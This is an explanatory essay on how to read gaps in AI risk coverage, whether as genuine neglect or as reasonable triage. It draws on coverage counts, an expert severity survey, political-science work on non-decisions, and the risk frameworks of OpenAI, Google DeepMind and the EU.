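# Telling neglected AI risks from those reasonably given low priority

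## What a gap in coverage shows and what it leaves open

Researchers, companies and public bodies have drawn up dozens of catalogues of the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. The entries range from biased hiring software and leaked personal data to AI-assisted weapons and systems that act against their users' wishes. A gap analysis compares a set of documents or institutions with such a catalogue to find which risks are missing. Gap analyses of AI laws, policies and company safety frameworks have found that some risks barely appear.

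People disagree about what a gap in coverage shows. It may be a sign of genuine neglect, where a risk gets little effort even though more effort on it would do more good than the same effort elsewhere. It may also reflect justified deprioritization, where a risk gets little attention because it is minor, nobody can do much about it, or something else handles it. The two look the same in a table of counts, but anyone with a fixed budget of staff, legislative time or research money needs to tell them apart.

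Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (September 2026), for example, scored 684 US federal documents against 24 risks in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. The security of AI systems came up in 332 documents, risks from interactions between AI systems in nine, and the welfare of AI systems in none.

### How the counts come about

A gap analysis needs a list of risks, a collection of documents, and a rule for deciding when a document covers a risk. The choice of each affects the result.

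Hung and colleagues took their list from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The repository team extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The subdomain on system security covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit in AI systems, developers' tools and hardware. The subdomain on multi-agent risks includes collusion between AI systems and failures that cascade from one system to the next. The subdomain on AI welfare and rights covers the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient.

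Being on this list doesn't show that a risk is important. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or how severe each risk is, and a subdomain could be included with little support. AI welfare appears in two of the 74 frameworks and multi-agent risks in 7% of them, so specialists who set out to catalogue AI risks have mostly left out the same two topics that federal drafters leave out. Because the average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, almost any document will look incomplete beside a list that combines all the frameworks.

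The documents come from an archive that Arnold, Schiff and colleagues presented in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024). AGORA holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that directly and substantively address AI. It excludes bills that mention AI only in passing or only in their introductory "findings of Congress", as well as most general law from before modern machine learning. Hung and colleagues kept only the US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They gave proposed and enacted texts equal weight, including bills that died in committee.

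The counts also depend on how the archive divides laws. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the archive, staff split large mixed laws into separate "documents", one for each part that deals with AI. The usual case is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defense policy. Of the 147 enacted congressional documents in the Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, only 36 came from any other law. Splitting laws this way probably raises the count for risks that defense committees focus on, likely including system security, though nobody has measured by how much.

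Each document is scored from 1 to 3 on a risk. It scores 1 if it does not mention the risk, and 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. It scores 3, "good coverage", if it sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which typically takes a paragraph or more. The text has to address the risk itself, so a bill that sets up an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it also describes how oversight could break down.

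From these scores come two measures of coverage, that is, of how far a set of documents addresses a risk:

- Breadth = documents that score 2 or 3 ÷ all 684 documents
- Depth = documents that score 3 ÷ documents that score 2 or 3

The table gives both for six of the 24 risks, with breadth worked out from the counts that Hung and colleagues report.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
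|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | undefined |

Toxic content and environmental harm have the same breadth, but drafters who raise these risks often write detailed rules for toxic content and almost never do for environmental harm. A study that measured only breadth would have missed this difference. Depth, however, becomes erratic when few documents mention a risk. Only one of the nine documents that mention multi-agent risks scored 3. If one more had, depth would have doubled to 22%, the same as for system security.

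Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the team picked it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test, and a systematic validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, published results from a March 2026 snapshot of the archive. The initiative warns that the models tended to record coverage wherever a text used the language of governance. Such errors push counts up, so the true figure for system security may be somewhat below 332, but they are a poor explanation for a count of zero.

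Breadth near 100% would be unrealistic. One document in the collection is a section of a flood-forecasting law that names AI as a possible research priority for a fellowship program, and its drafters had no reason to discuss collusion between AI agents. Low breadth is meaningful only in comparison with other risks in the same collection. Hung and colleagues therefore say they measure documentary attention, and they add that a thinly covered risk is not necessarily badly governed.

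### Why a count might be low

Nine documents out of 684 is a fact in need of an explanation, and there are at least six candidates.

- The risk is minor. Drafters who pass over it for larger harms are spending their time well.
- The risk has low tractability, meaning that a given increase in effort would remove little of it. Hung and colleagues suggest something close to this for multi-agent risks: the subject is new and highly technical, and the rules on who answers for harm done by an AI agent remain underdeveloped.
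- A general mechanism already reduces the risk. This is a law, institution or technical safeguard that nobody wrote for that particular AI risk but that works against it all the same.
- The relevant documents exist, but the collection leaves them out. A study of federal texts will miss state laws and private standards, and Hung and colleagues note that some national security documents may be secret.
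- Somebody considered the risk and made a bad decision to leave it alone.
- Nobody thought about it.

Several of these can be true at once. A new risk may be hard to regulate and, perhaps partly for that reason, unknown to most legislators.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which made the counts, has offered different explanations for thin coverage. In the *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of its results, it wrote that thin coverage may stem from a lack of attention to the subjects as a whole. It later attributed a similar pattern to how mature each topic is in policy debate, whether legal or technical frameworks exist to deal with it, and how directly it maps onto concepts regulators already use. If legislators have not noticed a risk, someone should tell them about it, but if they lack the tools to handle it, telling them will do little until the tools exist. Both explanations fit the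 counts equally well, and the Initiative offered them as possibilities without testing either.

### Whether anyone decided, and whether the result was right

The six explanations concern different questions. Inattention explains how the low attention came about. Severity, tractability and general protection bear on whether more attention would be worthwhile. A bad decision involves both questions. If the count is low only because the collection left out relevant documents, then attention to the risk was never low.

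Once that last possibility is out of the way, two questions remain: was the low attention deliberate, and was it warranted?

| | Low attention was warranted | Low attention was not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Drafters weigh a risk and leave it to a regulator who already handles it well | A company leaves its own market power out of its safety framework because binding rules would cost it money |
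| **Not deliberate** | Nobody thinks of a risk that existing law happens to cover | A serious and reducible risk falls between the remits of several agencies, and nobody raises it |

Leaving out a risk on purpose can be sensible. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts which risks worried them most and allowed each three choices. One expert deliberately left out privacy breaches and data leaks, explaining in writing that they were highly probable but that governance and technical safeguards would probably bring them under control soon. That forecast may prove wrong, but without the written comment, readers could not have distinguished this expert from someone who had never considered privacy.

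Drafters who consider a risk and leave it out can also be wrong. In *Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026), Covi Franklin argues that AI companies' frameworks deal well with risks that overlap with the companies' commercial interests and leave out those where the companies are part of the problem, such as market concentration and worker displacement. Franklin's point is about what self-governance can achieve, not an accusation of bad faith against any company. But if a company's drafters discussed market concentration and dropped it, that discussion is no evidence that the public is better off.

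Accidental omissions are sometimes harmless. Suppose no federal drafter has ever considered that someone might use an AI system to forge a will. Forgery is a crime whatever tool the forger uses, so the oversight does little harm. Reformers worry instead about the case in the bottom right of the table, where nobody considered a risk that someone should have considered.

Genuine neglect, then, covers the whole right-hand column, including risks that somebody considered and wrongly set aside. Justified deprioritization covers the left-hand column. The term suggests that someone set priorities, but it also includes lucky omissions, because the reason for leaving the risk alone is sound whether or not anyone had it in mind. Whether anyone decided to leave a risk alone and whether doing so was right are separate questions that need separate evidence. A record of careful deliberation makes a good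 reason more likely, at least where the people deliberating had no stake in the answer, but the reason still needs to be checked.

Omissions are harder to interpret in a collection of documents, because no single person wrote it. The flood-forecasting provision reasonably omits AI agents, and hundreds of other narrow texts may reasonably omit them too. No one chose the total of nine. Many reasonable omissions can still add up to neglect if dealing with the risk was never anybody's job.

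The counts also don't show which row of the table a risk belongs in. If a drafter considers a clause on multi-agent risks and then deletes it, the final text won't show it. Committee hearings, earlier drafts and rejected amendments might show what happened, but they aren't among the 684 documents. Placing a risk in the right column instead requires knowing how much harm the risk would do, how much of that harm extra effort would prevent, and what protection already exists.

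### A separate measure of severity

The survey by Saeri and colleagues bears on the first of those facts, the amount of harm, and can be compared with the federal counts because it uses the same 24 subdomains. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

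Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. System security had 103 raters, multi-agent risks 109 and AI welfare 48. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

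They did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do and add no new AI-specific measures. This scenario includes existing law, so if the experts knew what the current laws and safeguards were, their ratings should describe residual risk, the risk that remains after those measures take effect. In "pragmatic mitigations", organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept that description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured quite different policies.

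The experts also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 economic sectors are to each risk, and how much responsibility each type of actor bears for addressing it. Hung and colleagues used the sector ratings, comparing how much federal documents cover finance, health care and other sectors with how vulnerable the experts rated those sectors. This comparison does not measure coverage against the severity of the risks themselves.

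The survey did not ask how tractable each risk is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it also handles AI welfare badly. Their severity scale lists ten areas of harm, among them physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but none covers harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which several found hard. Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the resulting low ratings as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant. The survey therefore offers no usable estimate of severity for AI welfare, the one risk that no federal document mentions.

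## The view that a gap is a sign of neglect

People who see gaps as neglect usually point to decision-makers' incentives. If decision-makers would not suffer from a risk themselves, and would lose money or votes by acting on it, they will probably do too little about it, however serious it is. On this view, a gap in coverage results from bad incentives, and anyone who wants to leave it unfilled has to justify doing so.

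A more innocent cause can have the same effect. In an announcement from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Peter Slattery of the AI Risk Repository worried that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews may "develop collective blind spots". A risk left out of the best-known lists can then be left out of laws too, for reasons unrelated to its size.

### Low scores for economic and social risks

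Covi Franklin makes the case at length in *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post from April 15, 2026. Franklin scored 21 instruments against 29 risk subcategories, including the European Union's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed in 2023, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An instrument scored 0 on a risk it did not mention, 1 if it only acknowledged the risk, 2 if it set specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed them up.

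The average score over all 609 pairs of instrument and subcategory was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the subcategories into eight categories, which gives 168 pairs. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% (three or four pairs) scored 3. Nearly all the pairs that scored 3 came from the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

| Category | Average of all 21 instruments | Anthropic's framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
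|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The remaining categories fall in between: long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67, information risks 0.62, and operational and infrastructure risks 0.48.

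Franklin attributes the ranking to the tools drafters already have, and concludes that governance "follows institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". AI companies and regulators know how to run safety evaluations, pay testers to attack a model and publish disclosures, so the risks these tools address get attention. Job losses and the decline of human skills would require labor ministries, education systems and welfare programs to act together, and nobody has yet built the institutions for that.

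Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Anthropic's 0.3 on economic risks means that its framework scored above zero on at least one of them, but the post does not explain whether 0.3 counts as "not addressed", so the 58% may be too high. Franklin chose instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), which favors alignment over employment. Several of the subcategories with almost no coverage are named after remedies, such as "macroprudential AI regulation" (rules to protect the economy as a whole), so an instrument could address the underlying danger in another way and still score 0.

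These choices probably don't fully explain the low economic scores, though. CSET mapped more than 950 documents from the AGORA archive and found that the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort was among the three least covered risks, along with AI welfare and multi-agent risks.

### Who could act and who would be harmed

The best evidence for the incentive argument comes from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated actors' vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. AI users and "affected stakeholders", people whom AI decisions affect even if they never use AI, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Affected stakeholders had median responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3 on most of them.

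Developers of general-purpose AI had the opposite profile. Their median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Their vulnerability rating was typically 3 or 4, and they were vulnerable more to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation than to the direct harms. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also had responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on most risks.

Economists speak of moral hazard when someone takes too much risk because other people bear the consequences. Competition makes this problem worse among AI developers. A company that delays a release to make it safer bears the losses from the delay, while its rivals carry on and the public gets most of the benefit. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, points out that enforceable rules would reduce this competitive disadvantage.

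Spreading responsibility across many actors may not help. Several layers of protection can be better than one, but Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which nobody acts because everyone shares the responsibility. Developers and governments, the two groups with the most responsibility, could also fail together, because competitive pressure gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

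All this makes it likely that too little is being done, but it does not show that any particular risk is neglected. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to crashes than the engineers who prevent them, yet aviation safety is not neglected. Saeri and colleagues make the same comparison, arguing that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability compensate for this mismatch in other safety-critical industries, and that comparable mechanisms for AI are only emerging or absent. The mismatch also appears on nearly all 24 risks, whether well covered or barely covered. It could explain why society does too little about AI risks in general, but not why system security comes up in hundreds of federal documents and multi-agent risks in nine.

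The ratings are also opinions about who ought to act, mostly from outsiders. Of the 227 experts who reported their type of organization, nine were at frontier AI companies and 12 in government. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its capability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so a high score could reflect any of these.

Franklin attributes the omissions in company frameworks to the companies' self-interest, which is a more plausible explanation of which risks get covered. At first sight the table fits this explanation, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind score 2.3 on alignment and almost nothing on economic risks.

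But the average instrument also scores almost nothing on economic risks. Removing the two companies raises that average only from 0.30 to about 0.32, and the remaining instruments include laws and declarations by governments, which have no market share to protect. Both companies score above average on governance and institutional risks, a category that includes regulatory capture and the concentration of AI laboratories. They could still score zero on market concentration itself, since the category average would not necessarily show this. Even so, self-interest in drafting cannot be the main reason for the low economic scores unless companies also influence what governments discuss.

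### Issues that never reach the agenda

Political scientists have argued about that kind of influence since the 1960s. Robert Dahl studied decisions on redevelopment, schools and political nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different people prevailed in each area, and concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman among the city's politicians. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that power also works by keeping issues from coming up for decision. They wrote that a person or group has power to the extent that it, consciously or not, "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts" (quoted in Daniel Little's essay *Lukes on power*, 2010). Scholars call the results non-decisions.

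Non-decisions are hard to study because nothing happens. Matthew Crenson found a way in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes recounts as a model in *Power* (1974). East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949 and Gary did not pass one until 1962. Gary had a strong party organization and depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization when it acted.

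U.S. Steel suppressed the issue of air pollution while doing very little. According to Crenson, the company's reputation for power was enough to stop people from raising the subject, because they anticipated how it would react. When campaigners approached its executives, the executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position. One campaigner thought an open fight would have achieved more.

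Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test the idea more widely. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. It also tended to be absent where people were concerned about business and industrial development, so one issue could crowd out another. Crenson traced part of this to the way pollution control puts its costs on a few companies, which will resist strongly, and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else. Rules on AI and employment might well divide costs and benefits in the same way.

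A gap analysis can borrow Crenson's method of comparing places with similar harm but different attention. If two cities have equally polluted air and only one acts, the amount of pollution can't explain the difference. Franklin's ranking compares different risks, so differences in severity, or in how easy the risks are to reduce, could explain some or all of the ranking.

Critics doubted that anyone could study non-decisions fairly. Nelson Polsby argued that an infinite number of things fail to happen, and that outsiders should not pick out the ones they consider important. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, the theory may be wrong. Both objections apply to gap analyses, in which researchers start with a list of risks and look for those that aren't being discussed.

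Lukes replies that difficulty in proving that power was exercised is not evidence that it wasn't. To support a claim that it was, a researcher needs reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently, and an account of what stopped them. Crenson had both for Gary. He had reason to think residents would have acted sooner, because people in comparable cities had chosen cleaner air and hardly anyone would dispute that residents were better off not being poisoned. U.S. Steel's reputation explains the delay.

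Lukes says this argument holds only if cleaner air would not have put people out of work. That is a lot to assume in a city with one dominant employer. If U.S. Steel might have cut production in response to an ordinance, Gary had more to lose than East Chicago did, and some of its silence may have been prudent. The comparison therefore shows neglect only if the two cities faced similar losses from acting as well as similar harm from pollution.

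Even when two places are well matched, the difference between them may have a cause other than corporate power. In *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, Szymanski (2025) asks why New Jersey built a stronger system of controls after the Second World War while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind. Both states were densely populated, heavily industrialized and anxious to keep their economies competitive. Szymanski looks for the answer in the institutions each state inherited. This explanation is closer to Franklin's remark about institutional capability than to the U.S. Steel story.

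A similar study of AI might compare two countries whose workers use the same AI tools in similar jobs, to find out why one legislature debates job losses and the other does not. A country that hosts a large AI developer would be a poor match for one that doesn't, because the host can regulate the developer more directly and has more tax revenue and employment at stake.

### When to expect missed opportunities

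Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, considers the problem more generally in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which asks when a person should believe that everyone else has missed something valuable. In the stock market such beliefs are usually mistaken, because anyone who notices an underpriced share can buy it and profit, so obvious bargains don't last. But a mistake that nobody profits from correcting can last for decades, even when it is easy to see.

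Yudkowsky describes three situations in which this happens. Decision-makers may gain little from deciding well. Someone may have the necessary information but no way to convince them that it is reliable. Or several parts of a system may have to change at once, so that nobody benefits from moving first. AI policy plausibly has all three problems. Developers do not bear most of the harm, legislators struggle to judge which technical experts to believe, and a company that adopts a costly safeguard alone may lose customers to one that does not.

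So far this supports reading gaps as neglect. The absence of a rule is weaker evidence that the rule would be useless than the absence of bargains in the stock market is that shares are fairly priced. But Yudkowsky also distinguishes inadequacy from exploitability, which are easy to confuse. A system is *inadequate* if it leaves unclaimed large benefits that would take fairly few resources to obtain. It is *exploitable* if someone who notices those benefits can claim them.

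Yudkowsky's own example of a benefit that someone could claim concerns winter depression, which doctors often treat with a light box. When the usual box didn't help his partner, he looked for research on using far more light and found none. The couple hung a large number of bulbs at home, which seemed to work, and they didn't need anyone's permission to try it. A person who notices that no law deals with AI-driven unemployment can't fix that alone. They have to ask legislators to act, and the incentives that kept those legislators from acting will still be there.

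Bad incentives can therefore cause a risk to be handled badly and also make additional work on it ineffective, in which case the risk would not count as genuinely neglected. For example, a campaigner in a town like Gary could be entirely right about the air pollution and still spend years campaigning without effect.

### From the lowest scores to the best use of effort

Franklin moves quickly from the scores to a recommendation. For policymakers, the post argues, the economic, human and operational categories offer the "highest marginal return on new governance investment". They have the lowest scores, and early work on a problem often achieves more than later work. Three further premises have to hold before the conclusion follows:

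- Little effort is going into these risks anywhere, including under laws that the 21 instruments leave out.
- The risks are about as harmful as the better-covered ones, or harmful enough to make up for other disadvantages.
- A given amount of new effort would remove a comparable share of the harm.

On the first premise, Franklin grants that outcomes depend partly on how well non-AI policies and institutions can be extended to AI, but does not measure this. On the second, the post describes the eleven least covered subcategories as substantial, high-impact risks that appear regularly in safety research and strategic assessments. That is a reason to investigate them, but it is not an estimate of the harm they could cause. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT group behind the AI Risk Repository, was more careful in MIT CSAIL's announcement of the repository, saying that organizations should notice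 if everyone focuses on one risk and overlooks others "of similar importance". A coverage score does not measure whether risks are similarly important.

Franklin's own account casts doubt on the third premise. If economic risks require coordination between ministries that have never worked together on AI, early effort will go into building institutions and will do little to reduce harm. Suppose a year of a regulator's time would remove 2% of the harm from a well-covered risk but only 0.5% of the harm from an uncovered one. The uncovered risk would have to be more than four times as harmful for the year to be better spent on it.

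The post also contains a rival answer. It calls enforcement the "binding constraint" and places little value on further voluntary frameworks and declarations, because the machinery to monitor, audit and punish is scarce. If that is right, a new inspector might do the most good in alignment or security, which are among the better-covered categories and have detailed commitments that nobody has the power to enforce. Franklin recommends work on both enforcement and the thinly covered risks but does not compare their returns.

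The remark that governance follows capability has a similar weakness, because it would also be true of regulators who knew exactly how harmful each risk is and spent every hour where it would prevent the most harm. Other things being equal, they would start with the risks for which they have working tools, because an hour of work prevents more harm there. Their rules would then cover model testing at length and job losses only briefly.

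Capability is part of tractability, so sensible triage would produce the same pattern as neglect. To show that governance follows capability rather than the size of the risk, Franklin would also need to measure the size of the risks, which the matrix does not do.

### Tools that nobody has built

Franklin has a good reply. Triage takes the existing tools as given, as a surgeon on a night shift must. But over several years a hospital chooses what equipment to buy, and if it never buys any for a common illness, it can't defend itself by saying its surgeons had none.

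Regulatory tools likewise come from earlier decisions. Companies can test models for dangerous capabilities partly because they invested in such tests, for commercial as well as ethical reasons. Nobody with comparable resources had the same reasons to develop ways of tracking and cushioning job losses from AI. Incentives may therefore have determined which tools exist, and so which risks get covered. Even if every drafter chose sensibly among the available tools, some risks could still have been neglected.

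Crenson's work suggests how such a pattern could sustain itself. According to Lukes, Crenson thought that keeping an issue off the agenda denies minority opinions the chance to become majority opinions. If the public doesn't debate a problem, few people demand new institutions to deal with it, and a drafter can then reasonably call the problem too hard because those institutions don't exist.

If this reply is accepted, the two sides have to argue about whether building the missing tools would be a good investment. Those who call the gap neglect have to show that it would be, and those who defend it as triage have to show that it wouldn't, as well as pointing out that the tools are missing. The answer depends on what the new institutions would cost and how much harm they would eventually prevent, which neither side can work out from the coverage scores.

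The incentive argument does help in deciding where to begin. Inaction by decision-makers is some evidence that a harm is small or hard to prevent if they would suffer it themselves, but much weaker evidence if other people would. One of Franklin's proposals suits the second case well. Companies would have to report AI-driven changes in their workforce above a set threshold, much as banks report large exposures. The reports would give labor ministries some of the capability they lack, and would be worth having even if the job losses turned out to be small, because nobody can yet be sure how large they will be.

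## The view that many gaps reflect reasonable choices

Everyone who drafts a law or a safety framework has limited time, staff and money, and so has to leave some risks to other people or to a later date. Defenders of triage think many gaps come from sensible choices about which risks to leave. In their view, a critic has to show that a particular omission was a mistake, and a low count isn't enough to show that.

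Standard advice on managing risk supports this view. Saeri and colleagues cite two guides, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO 31000. NIST says organizations must triage because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. Under ISO 31000, organizations rank risks by expected harm, meaning impact weighted by likelihood, and divide their effort in proportion to it.

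Read literally, the ISO rule would give every risk some effort, so a risk that accounted for 1% of the expected harm would get 1% of the effort. The case for leaving out some risks altogether depends on fixed costs. When OpenAI "tracks" a risk, for example, its staff have to work out how the harm could come about, set thresholds, build tests, run them on each major new model and prepare safeguards. If 1% of the budget won't pay for one working test, the money does more good elsewhere.

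Tracking a risk can also lead to delays and extra computing later, when a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also added monitoring, which it estimated increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

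A company could hardly attach consequences like these to all 24 risks in the MIT catalogue. Mentioning every risk is easy only if little follows from each mention, and a document like that doesn't help readers decide what to do first.

### Keeping watch on low-ranked risks

Many public regulators already work this way. Under risk-based regulation, an agency ranks firms or activities by the danger they pose and concentrates on the most dangerous. In *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012), Julia Black and Robert Baldwin consider what agencies should do about the rest. Ignoring low-risk firms and activities would usually mean ignoring most of what an agency regulates. Small risks can also add up, grow, or turn out to be larger than the agency thought. Black and Baldwin therefore look for suitable ways to deal with low risks and want agencies to be able to justify their choices openly.

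For example, an agency might inspect a random sample of low-ranked firms each year. If inspectors find more problems than the ranking predicted, the agency can revise the ranking.

The reason a risk ranks low determines what the agency should watch for. Some risks would do little harm even if nobody controlled them, and their ranking should change when evidence of greater harm appears. Others rank low only because a control is working. For example, a chemical plant with good safety valves belongs near the bottom of the list only as long as someone maintains the valves.

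### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list of severe risks for which it tests its models. The list belongs to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on potentially catastrophic capabilities. The revised version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

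- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

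OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its rules forbid using its products for political manipulation, campaigning or lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people see where online content came from.

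*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports mixed reactions to OpenAI's decision to downgrade the risk of persuasion. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher said that the risk is hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical or biological attack. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive.

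Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the highest danger level in the framework's first version, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A terms-of-service rule looks like a weak defense against such a model, because it takes effect only after people have access. Under the first version, OpenAI had promised not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk.

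OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not explain why persuasion doesn't meet it. The definition counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage, so using AI to swing a national election would qualify only if deaths or huge losses followed. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues used a scale on which the collapse of democracy worldwide counts as catastrophic in itself. Two people who agree on the likely effects of AI persuasion could therefore rate its severity very differently if they used different standards.

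The other tests give less clear results. The ability to hold personal conversations with millions of voters at almost no cost is new, although propaganda existed long before 2021. Public opinion usually shifts slowly enough for others to respond, but an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

### Google DeepMind's opposite decision

Five months later Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a danger threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model crosses it if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. They justified the addition by citing the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people.

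*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers instructed AI models to manipulate people, for example in simulated investment decisions and in choices between dietary supplements. The models had the least success on health topics, and success in one field did not predict success in another.

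These results weaken the claim that nobody can test for manipulation before release, but they also suggest that no single test will show whether a model is dangerously manipulative in general. King also cautions that behavior in a laboratory may not predict behavior outside it.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the threshold for manipulation but labeled it "exploratory". It also explained how well developers should guard against theft of a model that reaches it. The company reasoned that security measures that would greatly hold back innovation are hard to justify, because manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

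OpenAI had also pointed to societal solutions, and its fifth test counts against listing slow harms. So the companies may disagree less about manipulation itself than about how to use the same observations. OpenAI used them to decide whether to list the risk, while Google DeepMind used them to decide how much protection a listed risk needs. Both approaches are defensible, so persuasion's absence from OpenAI's list is weak evidence that the company overlooked something.

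A company also needs reasons to include a risk, since each new category takes staff away from the others. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomed the 2026 version overall, but thought that the company could better justify its thresholds and that it still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

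### Manipulation in the European code

In July 2025, between the two companies' decisions, the European Union published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and judge whether their models pose them on a large enough scale.

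The split has a basis in the AI Act, which limits these duties to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has separate rules for uses such as hiring. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made previously mandatory testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final code still divides risks into those developers must always assess and those they must consider.

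Google signed the code shortly before its AI division added manipulation to the risks covered by its framework. Flynn and colleagues attributed the addition to research, but signing the code may also have contributed.

OpenAI also signed the code, and in 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of the code and a California law. The framework restores harmful manipulation to OpenAI's list of risks, alongside the other three, but describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability only for those three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

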